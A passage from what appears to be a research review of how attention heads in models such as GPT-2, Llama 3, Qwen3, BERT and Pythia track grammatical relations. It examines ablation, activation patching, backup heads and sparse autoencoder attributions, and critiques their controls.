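The chain scores much higher than its first link in every model. In the three left-to-right models, all nine chains score higher than their first links, although some only slightly. For example, Qwen3's best head found 52.5% of pairs like "wonder" and "he" in "You wonder if he was manipulating the market", compared with 52.3% of pairs like "wonder" and "manipulating".

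The second link is harder to beat. The chain beats both of its links in 20 of 27 cases across the nine chains and three left-to-right models. One exception is obl+case in Llama 3, where the best head for the second link, between "chair" and "on", does better than the best head for the chain. In BERT-large, the chain beats both links in only two of nine cases.

BERT differs here partly because it can attend to later words. At "on", it can attend directly to "chair". A left-to-right model can't, so "sat" is the only word in the example that "on" could sensibly attend to. At "chair", the left-to-right model can attend to three grammatical partners: "the", "on" and "sat". A head's prediction can only be one of them, so the long link from "chair" to "sat" is harder to find than the short one from "on" to "sat". BERT also has two chances to get each pair right, because Sashida and colleagues count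 a prediction as correct if either word attends most to the other.

Reading from left to right also limits what a head at the preposition can track. "She ate the pizza with a fork" and "She ate the pizza with olives" are identical up to "with", but UD connects "with" to "ate" in the first sentence, by the chain obl+case, and to "pizza" in the second, by nmod+case (nmod marks a noun that modifies another noun). A head at "with" has to attend to the same word in both sentences, so it must get one of them wrong. It can learn which attachment is more likely, but it can't distinguish the two chains because "fork" or "olives" comes later.

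### Does distance explain the advantage?

Sashida and colleagues found that the chains they studied typically spanned fewer words than the corresponding single links. For example, "on" comes right after "sat", while "chair" is three words away. They suggested that this could make the chains easier to attend to. To check whether heads were simply attending to the previous word, they recalculated the scores for their three most frequent chains without pairs of adjacent words.

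They don't report the score of a previous-word rule, which the BERT studies used as a baseline, but their counts are enough to work it out. For example, 4,754 of the 9,095 obl+case pairs remained after they removed adjacent words. The other 4,341, or 47.7%, are pairs that a previous-word rule would get right. This table gives the same figure for each chain and its first link, followed by the scores of the best heads:

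| Relation | Previous-word rule | GPT-2 XL, all pairs | GPT-2 XL, not adjacent | Llama 3, not adjacent | Qwen3, not adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obl+case (sat, on) | 47.7% | 71.1% | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.3% |
| obl (sat, chair) | 2.0% | 40.5% | 40.7% | 31.4% | 26.2% |
| conj+cc (apples, and) | 41.9% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| conj (apples, pears) | 0.1% | 39.1% | 39.1% | 47.8% | 45.6% |
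| nmod+case (head, of) | 85.2% | 76.4% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 44.0% |
| nmod (head, firm) | 0.9% | 42.3% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 32.0% |

Sashida and colleagues conclude that the main patterns persist when adjacent words are excluded. This holds for obl+case, where the chain still scores well ahead in all three models. But for "apples and pears" the chain now scores below its first link in every model, and for "the head of the firm" it stays ahead only in Qwen3. The high scores for nmod+case in the full data are not evidence of syntax, because the previous-word rule scores higher than the best head in each of the three models.

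For obl+case, GPT-2 XL's best head beats the previous-word rule by 23 points, and at least one head finds more than half of the verbs that aren't next to the preposition. That head must be doing something other than attending to the previous word, but it could still be following a simple rule such as "attend to the nearest verb on the left".

Excluding adjacent pairs also doesn't remove the difference in distance. In "placed the book on the shelf", "on" is three words from the verb and "shelf" is five. A fairer test would compare pairs at equal distances, such as "placed" and "on" in this sentence with "sat" and "chair" in the other, since both pairs are three words apart.

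*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* gives some evidence of how much distance could matter. It fitted a regression to its probe's accuracy on 42 dependencies in BERT. Distance and the variety of governors together accounted for 74% of the variation between relations. With the other factors held fixed, the regression predicts an accuracy about 28 points lower for a relation whose words are three times as far apart. GPT-2 XL's gap between obl+case and obl is 31 points. Governor variety can't explain this gap, because the chain and its first link start from the same verbs. The comparison is rough, because the regression was fitted to a probe rather than to attention heads, and the average distances won't match those in "He sat on the chair". But it suggests that distance alone could produce a gap of about the right size.

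Attention also falls off with distance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) averaged the attention of all heads in several small models. A token ten places back received 38% to 52% less attention than one five places back, depending on the model. At 50 places the reduction was 79% to 90%, and beyond that it levelled off. A head therefore needs a strong preference for the right word to pick it out from a distance.

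### One list of heads or two?

Sashida and colleagues also ranked all the heads twice, once by accuracy on obl and once by accuracy on obl+case. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.639 in GPT-2 XL, 0.555 in Qwen3 and 0.374 in Llama 3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They infer that some heads handle both relations while others specialise in one, and that specialisation is greatest in Llama 3.

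This fits a many-to-many mapping, but a correlation over such long lists of heads isn't a good measure of one. The plotted ranks in GPT-2 XL run to about 1,200, the model's total number of heads, and most of those heads follow neither relation well. Two models could have the same correlation even if the two relations shared all of their top ten heads in one model and none in the other. The number of shared heads near the top would be more informative, but the published results don't include it.

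A positive correlation would also appear if some heads generally attend to content words and others don't. Any two relations that involve verbs would then have similar head rankings. Repeating the comparison for two largely unrelated dependencies would show how much of the agreement is specific to this pair.

### Flattening the attention

To test whether the models use these heads, Sashida and colleagues disabled them by flattening their attention. A flattened head still reads from earlier tokens and writes to the residual stream, but it no longer selects among those tokens. The first token is an exception because many heads attend to it heavily whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink.

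Dangal and Shakya found a case of this by accident, when the position they were measuring, 100 tokens back, happened to be the start of the text. In a small Llama model, that position received on average 3.7 times as much attention as a token five places back. The first token contributes little to the output, so a head with nothing relevant to read can put its weight there fairly harmlessly. If an experimenter spread this weight over the other tokens, the head would write a mixture of their contents at positions where it normally writes almost nothing. The model might then fail because of the added noise, even if it had never depended on the head.

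Sashida and colleagues therefore leave the first token's weight unchanged and divide the rest equally. If the first token is position 0 and has weight αᵢ₀ when the model is at position i, the new weights are:

α′ᵢ₀ = αᵢ₀, and α′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ₀) / i for j = 1, …, i

Suppose a start marker comes before "He sat on", and a head at "on" gives 60% of its attention to the marker, 5% to "He", 30% to "sat" and 5% to "on" itself. Flattening leaves the marker at 60% and gives each of the three words 13.3%.

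They flattened the top 10% of heads for obl, the top 10% for obl+case, and then all the heads on either list. They measured the effect on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage and usually needs more than the final sentence to do it. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Heads flattened | Number of heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
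| top 10% for obl | 120 | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| top 10% for obl+case | 120 | 4.81 points | 25.17 points |
| either list | between 120 and 240 | 7.11 points | 32.99 points |

All of these drops were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. Flattening the heads for the chain caused a larger drop than flattening those for the single link, and eight of the nine pairs generally showed the same pattern. The exception was parataxis, a loose category for clauses placed side by side, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing". Flattening its heads caused about the same drop as flattening random ones.

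The combined set does the most damage partly because it contains more heads. However, its effect also exceeds the sum of the other two sets' effects (6.16 points on BLiMP and 29.87 on LAMBADA), even though that sum counts any shared heads twice. The heads on one list may partly make up for the loss of those on the other, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Or a little damage of any kind may have little effect on a model, with performance falling faster as the damage grows.

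### A test of a relation, or general damage?

Flattening the heads for obl+case reduced accuracy by 25 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting words from a long context, but by only 5 points on a test of grammar. This is hard to explain as the loss of one grammatical relation. If these heads mainly connected prepositions with verbs, one would expect a larger drop on the grammar test, although the two tests differ in difficulty and in how far accuracy can fall.

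Copying may be a better explanation. Almost half of the obl+case pairs are adjacent, so heads that usually attend to the previous word will rank high on the obl+case list. Induction heads depend on these previous-word heads, and the missing word in LAMBADA usually appears earlier in the passage, so flattening them could stop the model from copying the answer. The obl list would include fewer previous-word heads, because only 2% of obl pairs are adjacent, and flattening the heads on that list did much less harm. Sashida and colleagues could test this explanation by removing the previous-word heads from both lists and repeating the comparison.

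BLiMP isn't specific enough to settle the matter either, because none of its 67 sets of sentence pairs is about attaching a prepositional phrase to a verb. In Sashida and colleagues' results for the individual sets, the heads for the chain tend to do slightly more damage across many of them, which looks more like a general loss than a selective one. A more direct test would compare sentences that need the relation with similar sentences that don't, as Elhelo and Geva did with their control tasks.

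The random heads are also a weaker control than they seem. Flattening barely changes a head that gives 95% of its attention to the first token, because it moves only part of the remaining 5%. A head that scores well on a relation can't do this most of the time, since it has to give the right word more attention than any other token, including the first. Flattening therefore probably changes the selected heads more than the random ones, and would do more damage even if the selected heads had nothing to do with syntax. In Llama 3, where the advantage over random heads on LAMBADA was smallest, this effect may account for most of the difference. A better control would use random heads in which flattening moves as much attention as it does in the selected heads.

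Given these weaknesses, the experiment shows that the models need some of the heads that attend to nearby content words, but not that a small set of heads represents obl+case. A tenth of all heads is 102 in Llama 3 and 115 in Qwen3, and even flattening 5% disables more than 50 in each model.

### The dispute over attention weights

Sashida and colleagues acknowledge the more basic objection that attention weights may not show what matters to a model's output. They cite two studies often used to support this objection.

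In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested models that classify reviews and questions by topic or rating. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and found that the model's decision rarely changed. They then removed more and more words or sentences until it changed. This usually took more removals in order of attention than in order of gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each weight affects the decision.

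These models were not transformers. Some had recurrent layers, which read a text word by word and carry information along, before the final layer that combined the results by attention. Others had convolutional layers, which mix each word only with its close neighbours, and others had neither. In the last group, attention did about as well as the gradients. The researchers concluded that the recurrent layers had spread information from a few important words across many positions, so it mattered less which position the model attended to. They also warned that multi-head attention could behave differently. But transformers mix information between positions too, so a head in a middle layer that attends to "sat" may be reading what an earlier head stored there about "He".

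Other replies concerned the kind of task. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace in 2019 by arguing that attention can provide one explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on this argument to justify using attention scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that equal weights on every word worked about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). If a model doesn't need attention for a task, changing its attention reveals little. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) raised the same problem for text classification and doubted that the results would carry over to tasks such as translation.

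The second study that Sashida and colleagues cite, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022), did use transformers. The researchers replaced the attention pattern of every head in BERT and similar models with that head's average pattern over many texts. A head could still attend to the previous word, but its attention no longer depended on which words the text contained. They then trained a small classifier on the output of each altered model. Performance on six tasks fell by only 8% on average, and replacing half of the heads usually made little difference.

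Performance fell much more than average on CoLA, the task closest to syntax, in which the model judges whether sentences are acceptable English. The smaller RoBERTa's score fell from 0.47 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing, while its score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93. Removing the heads' output altogether reduced the CoLA score to 0.09, so fixed patterns preserved a little over half of attention's contribution to this task, and the rest required attention that varies with the sentence. The models that initially performed best also lost the most. The study is therefore better evidence that attention matters for grammar than its usual summary suggests.

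More recent work supports this. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) fixed a quarter of the heads in a small left-to-right model to their average attention patterns halfway through training. This raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by just 0.77%, but choosing the heads at random nearly doubled that increase. The heads that were easiest to fix spread their attention widely, giving 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. Most dependencies fall within that range, so the heads that could track them are probably among those whose patterns need to vary with the text.

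Dangal and Shakya tested whether function words such as "on" and "the" become more influential when they receive more attention. They raised these words' matching scores in every head, which increased the attention the words received by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model did no better or worse at using context. They concluded that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of how much attention they get. However, they had verified the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while the behavioural tests used distances of 40 to 90.

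*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* blocked all attention to and from function words in a small model trained on normal English. The model's accuracy on BLiMP fell significantly, though the size of the effect varied between training runs. Deleting the words altogether did more harm. These results are compatible with Dangal and Shakya's, because a model's accuracy can depend on attention to a word without improving when that attention is strengthened. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* also found heads that attend strongly to a relation but make little difference to the translation.

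Attention patterns are a reasonable way to find candidate heads, but it takes an intervention to show what those heads do. Flattening removes both a head's habitual positions and its response to particular words, while Hassid and colleagues' averaging removes only its response to words. Applying both methods to the heads for obl+case would help to separate the two effects. If averaging did almost no damage, these heads would matter mainly for the positions they attend to, and the relation would have little to do with it. If it did nearly as much damage as flattening, their attention would have to depend on the content of the words, as it should in a head that tracks a grammatical relation.

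## Altering particular heads: translation, sentence transformation and ambiguous words

The flattening experiment disabled a tenth of a model's heads at once, so it can't show what any one of them does. Four recent studies instead altered single heads or pairs, each for a particular linguistic task. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that one head in Llama 3 8B strongly influences word order in translation. But in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model turns one sentence into another and found that many heads contribute but none is decisive. Much of this contrast probably comes from how the researchers altered the heads and what they measured.

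| Task | Models | Intervention | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| choosing the word order in a translation | mGPT 1.3B, Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3 8B | replace a head's output with its output on another prompt | probabilities of eight possible next words |
| translating words that depend on context | EuroLLM 1.7B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B | force a head to give 99% of its attention to one word | how often the model prefers the right translation |
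| transforming a sentence, such as active to passive | Llama 3 8B | set the output of a head or MLP block to zero | drop in the probability of the right word |
| separating the senses of ambiguous nouns | Pythia 14M and 410M | set a head's query and key matrices to zero, which makes its attention uniform | match with human ratings of similarity |

### Swapping a head's output between prompts

The translation study of word order used activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt but replaces part of its internal activity with activity recorded from another prompt. If the prediction changes, the replaced part carried information that differs between the two prompts.

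French usually puts an adjective after its noun, while Dutch puts it before. In one pair of prompts, the model has to translate "I saw the green car" into French, continuing from "J'ai vu la", or "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, continuing from "Ik zag de". The right next words are "voiture" (car) and "rode" (red). The prompts differ in word order, language and content, and every combination of the three has its own next word. For example, if the French translation used Dutch word order, its next word would be "verte" (green).

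The researchers first replaced whole layers. In Llama 3, replacing an early layer did not change the prediction. The prediction became "verte" from layer 14, "groene" (Dutch for "green") from layer 17 and "rode" from layer 19. The model therefore seems to determine the word order first, then the language, then the content. This sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. But the separate effect on word order was small when averaged over languages. For noun phrases, the probability of words like "verte" rose by at most 10 percentage points in Aya Expanse, 9 in Llama 3 and 2 in mGPT.

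They then replaced one head at a time in the layer where the word order seemed to switch. For each head h and next word t, they calculated a ratio:

R(h, t) = P(t | h replaced) / average of P(t | hᵢ replaced) over all heads hᵢ in the layer

A head with a ratio of 1 has the same effect as the average head. Head 25 in layer 14 of Llama 3 and head 0 in layer 15 of Aya Expanse had ratios above 1 for every word that fits the new word order, and some of these ratios reached 3 to 5. In mGPT, the two strongest heads had ratios of only about 1.44 and 1.27, and the strongest also promoted the new language.

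The ratio measures how much a head stands out from the others, so a head can have a high ratio and still have little effect on the translation. Suppose "verte" has a probability of 3% when the researcher replaces one of 32 heads, and 1% when they replace any of the others. The average is 1.06%, so the first head's ratio is 2.8, yet the model would almost never write "verte". The search also covered only one layer of each model (32 of 1,024 heads in Llama 3), so other layers could contain heads that matter as much.

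The result for mGPT is hard to interpret for another reason. When the researchers replaced whole layers, the small effect on word order alone peaked at layer 7, but they looked for heads in layer 11. Word order might depend on many heads in mGPT, or layer 11 might contain little separate information about word order.

Word order depends on the language, so a head that seems to track word order could be tracking the language instead. To check this, the researchers replaced the head's output during translation into French with its average output for another language. Vietnamese puts the noun before the adjective, as French does, while German puts the adjective first. If the head tracks word order, the German average should shift the prediction towards an adjective, the Vietnamese average should change little, and neither should make German or Vietnamese words more likely. The results mostly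 fit this pattern, but the effect was small. For unknown reasons, it disappeared in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse when the original translation was into German.

The head's average outputs were also no more similar for languages that share a word order than for languages that don't. The researchers conclude that the head is sensitive to word order but doesn't represent it the same way across languages. But the average outputs also contain a lot of other information, which could hide a small component shared by languages with the same word order.

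This head influences whether a noun or an adjective comes next. Even if that makes it a word-order head, it isn't a head for adjective modifiers in the sense of the BERT studies, and the experiment doesn't test whether it links an adjective to its noun.

### Forcing a head to attend to one word

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* changes only where each head attends and leaves its OV circuit alone. The tasks involve words that a model can't translate without context. In "The lamp is old, but it works", for example, the German for "it" should be "sie", because the German word for "lamp" is feminine. The model gets a case right if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong word.

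To make a head attend to one chosen word with weight C, they changed that word's matching score before the softmax to

s = log( C / (1 − C) × Σₖ exp(sₖ) )

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. With C = 0.99, the fraction is 99. If the other exponentials add up to 10, the chosen word's exponential becomes 990, and it gets 990/1,000 of the attention. The other tokens share the remaining 1% in their original proportions.

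Testing ten relations on every head of EuroLLM 9B for one dataset would take 5,824 GPU hours. The researchers therefore used gradients to estimate which changes in attention would help most, and tested only the top 3% directly, which took 175 hours. This let them cover 50 combinations of model, target language and phenomenon.

These are some results for German pronouns in EuroLLM 1.7B, which originally got 83.1% of cases right. In the last column, the researchers had trained the layer's query and key matrices so that the head would attend to the word without being forced:

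| Layer-head | Word that receives the attention | Gain when forced | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-4 | earlier German noun | 2.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 18-6 | earlier German noun | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 18-6 | the token just before that noun | 2.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 21-15 | English pronoun | 3.6 points | 1.0 point |

General translation quality barely changed after this training, with BLEU scores of 20.9 to 21.4 compared with 21.4 before.

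Some heads helped with one phenomenon across languages. For example, head 20-13 helped in all four target languages with verbs that English omits but the target language requires, as in "She did". Other heads helped across different relations, languages and phenomena. EuroLLM 1.7B had two of these "general-purpose" heads, 18-6 and 18-14, and each of the other models had at least one.

The intervention overrides the QK circuit, so the benefit shared across relations is mainly evidence about the OV circuit. If head 18-6 passes on whatever useful information its target contains, forcing it onto any informative word would help. It would then have one broad function rather than a separate role for each relation, and "pronoun to noun" would be too narrow a description. The gains also show what a head could contribute if it attended to a word, even if it normally attends elsewhere.

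A head can also help without raising the score of the word it attends to. The researchers gave EuroLLM 1.7B sentences like the one about Mary and John. It scores the right name 5.26 logits above the wrong one in these sentences. The largest improvement, over 57%, came from forcing head 20-14 to attend to the first mention of the wrong name. This head presumably lowers the score of a name it attends to.

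For two heads that already attended strongly to a relevant word, the researchers tried attention weights from 1% to 99% and found no significant change in accuracy. They suspect these heads are dispensable because other heads attend to the same relation.

### Varying the sentences

*Start Making Sense(s)* varies its sentences to test whether heads follow a relation or just the position of a word. In the original sentences, an ambiguous noun comes right after a cue to its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" (the meat) and "friendly lamb" (the animal). The researchers measured the distance between a model's two vectors for each noun, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M, compared with about 64% for human judgments.

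Two heads in layer 3 of the 14M model began to attend strongly from the noun to its cue between about 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, as the model's score on this test rose. By the end of training, an average of 76% of head 2's attention went to the cue. But the cue always came just before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous word would have looked similar.

When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 mostly attended to "of". They then used sentences in which the cue was a verb ("He swung the bat") or another noun ("The pond was drained"). The heads that attended to verb cues were almost entirely different from those that attended to noun cues. Both groups were mostly in layer 6 and hardly overlapped with the original pair. So no head in the 14M model reliably links an ambiguous word to its cue.

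The 410M model did have heads that behaved consistently across the tests. Head 14 in layer 1, for example, attended to the cue in the original sentences, in sentences with "sort of" inserted, and in sentences where the cue was a verb or noun. It also attended to the original cues more than to previous words in general.

It is still unclear whether "disambiguation" is the right name for what these heads do. All the target words were ambiguous, so a head that links any noun to words that describe it or act on it could pass every test. The researchers suggest trying unambiguous phrases such as "marinated pork". If the heads behaved the same way on such phrases, a broader category would describe them better.

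### Removing heads, and the heads that compensate

Making the attention of the two 14M heads uniform reduced the model's score by about a fifth more than doing the same to other heads in their layer. In the 410M model, disabling the heads with the most robust attention had about a thirtieth of the effect. In its final layer, whose vectors best matched the human ratings, disabling these heads made no more difference than disabling the control heads. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so each head in the larger model probably contributes less. The researchers also tested the ablations only on the original sentences, the only ones with human ratings, so nobody has shown that the 410M model uses these heads when the sentences vary.

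Importance also moved between heads during training. Disabling head 1 in the 14M model did more harm early on, while disabling head 2 did more harm later. The researchers call this "passing the baton".

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to perform ten sentence transformations, such as turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist". The model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right. In a separate experiment, they zeroed heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured the drop in the probability of a word that marks the transformation. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was a bottleneck. MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

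The 65% figure probably overstates the importance of the MLP blocks. Zeroing one block removes all the MLP processing in a layer, but zeroing one head removes only 1/32 of the layer's attention, and the other heads can make up for some of the loss. Zeroing all the attention in a layer would be a fairer comparison.

The problem is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a model prefers the right word by 3.0 logits:

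| Heads removed | Preference for the right word | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | – |
| main head | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| backup head | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| both | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ablating these two heads separately gives effects that total 0.2, but ablating them together has an effect of 2.0. The backup head looks irrelevant in the intact model, but ablating it has an effect of 1.8 once the main head is gone. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any score that measures each head only in the intact model. Their method therefore looks for heads whose ablation effect grows once the main heads are gone.

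To check that the method finds backups for a particular set of heads, and not just heads that respond to any damage, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal harmed GPT-2 small about as much. With these sets, the method failed to identify the known backups, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 when they removed the main heads. When they removed the main heads and froze the backups at their original outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply, so the change in the backups causes much of the recovery.

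Rushing and Nanda also found compensation on ordinary text, for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B. Compensating heads don't all work the same way. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when the main heads in GPT-2 small are removed, the backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it. "Negative" heads, which normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict, attend to it less and so lower its score less. Two negative heads explain 39% of the compensation. Their usual effect is the opposite of the main heads' effect, so they aren't spare copies of them.

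Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that compensating components don't switch on at all. They put interventions on a scale λ, where +1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes the part that distinguishes two contrasting prompts, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. The contribution E of a later component then follows a straight line:

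E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the later component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, +0.5 when the signal is removed and +1.5 when it is reversed. The component responds to the signal in the same way in all three cases, though the increase can look like compensation for the lost signal. On a task about whether statements are true, 68 of 81 later components in four models followed such a line. So did seven of the ten heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small's name task, and all seven opposed the main signal.

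The number of heads behind a relation depends on whether backup heads are dormant. If they are, they help explain only the damaged model, and the intact model may depend on fewer heads than ablations suggest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that backup heads are active even in the intact model, although some of them work against the prediction. Their evidence is strongest for small and moderate changes to the signal. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off and is no longer linear.

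### One decisive head or many?

The results for Llama 3 may not conflict. The word-order study tested whether replacing a head's output with contrary information pushes the model towards a different order. The transformation study tested whether the model fails without the head. A head can have a strong effect in one test and a weak effect in the other. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, reversing a signal moves it twice as far as removing it, and zeroing a head can fall at different points for different prompts. Some of the difference between the results could therefore come from the strength of the intervention alone.

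Backup heads make this more likely. If a model relies mainly on one head but others take over when it is zeroed, zeroing heads one at a time will reveal no bottleneck. Swapping a head's output can also trigger compensation, but the other heads then have to outweigh the wrong information it introduces. It would help to zero head 25 in layer 14 during translation, both alone and together with its possible backups, and to swap head outputs during the sentence transformations.

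The measures are also biased towards different answers. The ratio R picks out the head furthest above the average in one layer, and every layer has such a head. Adding up small effects across a whole network makes a process look distributed, especially if some of those effects reflect general damage. A common measure, such as the share of the total effect from the top five heads in the whole model, would make the results much easier to compare.

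The tasks themselves probably differ too. Choosing between a noun and an adjective is one decision at one position, whereas making a sentence passive requires a model to find the object, put it first, choose an auxiliary and change the verb. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each of their transformations may combine several operations in different parts of the model. A single head could be decisive for one of these steps but not for the passive as a whole.

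The models differ too, but these studies can't isolate the reason. mGPT is much smaller than Aya Expanse and Llama 3, and its training data had a more balanced mix of languages. Even retraining the same model can put a function in a different layer. Nine versions of Pythia-14M that differed only in their random starting weights developed attention to the cue at about the same time, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

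## GPT-2 small: heads with several unrelated jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, whereas most of the experiments so far started from a relation or a task and then looked for heads. They estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated things. If so, linguistic relations could share heads without having anything else in common. Later work supports the claim that some heads have unrelated jobs, but also gives good reasons not to rely on the 90% figure.

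### Crediting features to heads

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite another model's internal vectors as sums of a few parts. It has a long list of directions, called features, and it has to reconstruct each vector by adding up a few of them in different amounts:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here z is a vector from the model, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is the amount of that feature, and b is a constant vector. For any given z, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as "this sentence is a question", even if each number in z mixes many things. To work out what a feature represents, they usually read the passages in which it is most active.

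Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. They took the outputs of the layer's 12 heads just before the matrix W_O and joined them end to end, which gives a vector of 768 numbers. Each feature's direction therefore divides into 12 slices, one per head. They credited a feature to the heads in proportion to the lengths of these slices:

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

Here dᵢₖ is the slice of feature i that belongs to head k. Take an invented layer with three heads, each with an output of two numbers, and a feature with the direction (3, 4, 0, 2, −1, 0):

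| | Slice | Length | Share of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 4) | 5 | 62.5% |
| Head B | (0, 2) | 2 | 25% |
| Head C | (−1, 0) | 1 | 12.5% |

Head A's share is more than half, and the other two heads' shares add up to more than a third. The real directions are all scaled to length 1, which doesn't change the shares. Kissane and colleagues describe the length of a slice as a proxy for how strongly a head writes the feature. This proxy can mislead, partly because W_O is applied afterwards and can stretch one head's slice more than another's.

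### Fourteen candidates for a single job

For each head, one of the researchers looked at the ten features with the largest share credited to that head and judged whether they were related:

| Top ten features | Heads | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| all related | 14 | 9.7% |
| all related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| more mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% estimate includes every head outside the first row. If the eight heads with minor exceptions also count as having a single job, the estimate falls to 85%.

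Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that ten features is a small number and that the ranking is imperfect. A head's main job could fill the whole top ten and hide its other jobs, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single job. The researchers therefore describe their figure as a lower bound on the number of heads with several jobs.

It is a lower bound only if the annotator was right about which features are unrelated. This can be difficult to judge, as with head 5.10 (head 10 in layer 5), whose ten features all promote words that fit the topic of the text. The annotator classified it as having several jobs because some of the topics are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say it could also be a general "context" head with a single job. They accept that they may have missed other single-job heads by looking at the wrong level of abstraction.

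They checked one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its top features suggested two behaviours: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10, one at a time. Ablating 10.2 increased the prediction error most on both tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses the head for both tasks, which seem to have little in common. But they checked only one of about 130 heads this way, and compared it only with the other heads in its layer.

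The features also revealed differences between heads that had seemed to do the same job. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but the features credited to 5.1 suggested that it acts only when at least two tokens match. Kissane and colleagues tested this on real text by replacing one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the token after the earlier match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. Labelling both heads "induction" would hide this difference, much as the label "adjective modifier" may hide a division between near and distant adjectives in BERT.

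### Successors, acronyms and indentation

Researchers had found individual heads with several jobs before this. *Successor Heads* describes heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "second" after "first". The researchers studied the strongest one in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text. They replaced its direct contribution to the model's prediction with its average contribution, and looked at the cases where the prediction got worse. They sorted these cases by simple rules:

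- Succession: the next token follows an item that the head attends to, as in "14- and 15".
- Acronyms: the next token is an acronym whose last letter begins the word that the head attends to most.
- Copying: the next token is one of the tokens that the head attends to.
- Greater-than: the next token comes later in a sequence than an item that the head attends to, but not directly after it, as with "first" and "third".

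Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit in these cases, and the other three behaviours together accounted for 33.1%. The remaining 28.7% did not fit any of the rules.

These four jobs probably aren't all separate. The head's weights generally favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so the greater-than behaviour could be a side effect of succession. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because they depend on a word's first letter rather than its place in a sequence. The researchers consider succession and acronyms clearly distinct, but note that the two can compete in the same context. For example, text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" might continue with "Second" or with "FLC".

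Succession also covers several relations that people would normally list separately, such as Monday-to-Tuesday and January-to-February. The head seems to handle them with one method. The researchers found components of the tokens' vectors that represent the last digit of an item's position. When they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the component for 5 and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth". Similar edits often worked for numbers and months, but not for days or letters. The head also seems to do at least one job unrelated to succession.

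Kadem and Zheng cite another example from 2023, a head in a four-layer model without MLP layers. Depending on the context, this head attended to the last few tokens, acted as an induction head, or attended from an indented line of code to an earlier line with a bigger indentation. Researchers wrote prompts for each behaviour and forced the head to attend to the start of the text at the one position where the behaviour mattered. The share of prompts for which the model's top prediction was right fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for the last few tokens. Disrupting the head at other positions made little difference. Intervening at specific positions is more informative than ablating the whole head, because it tests each behaviour where it occurs.

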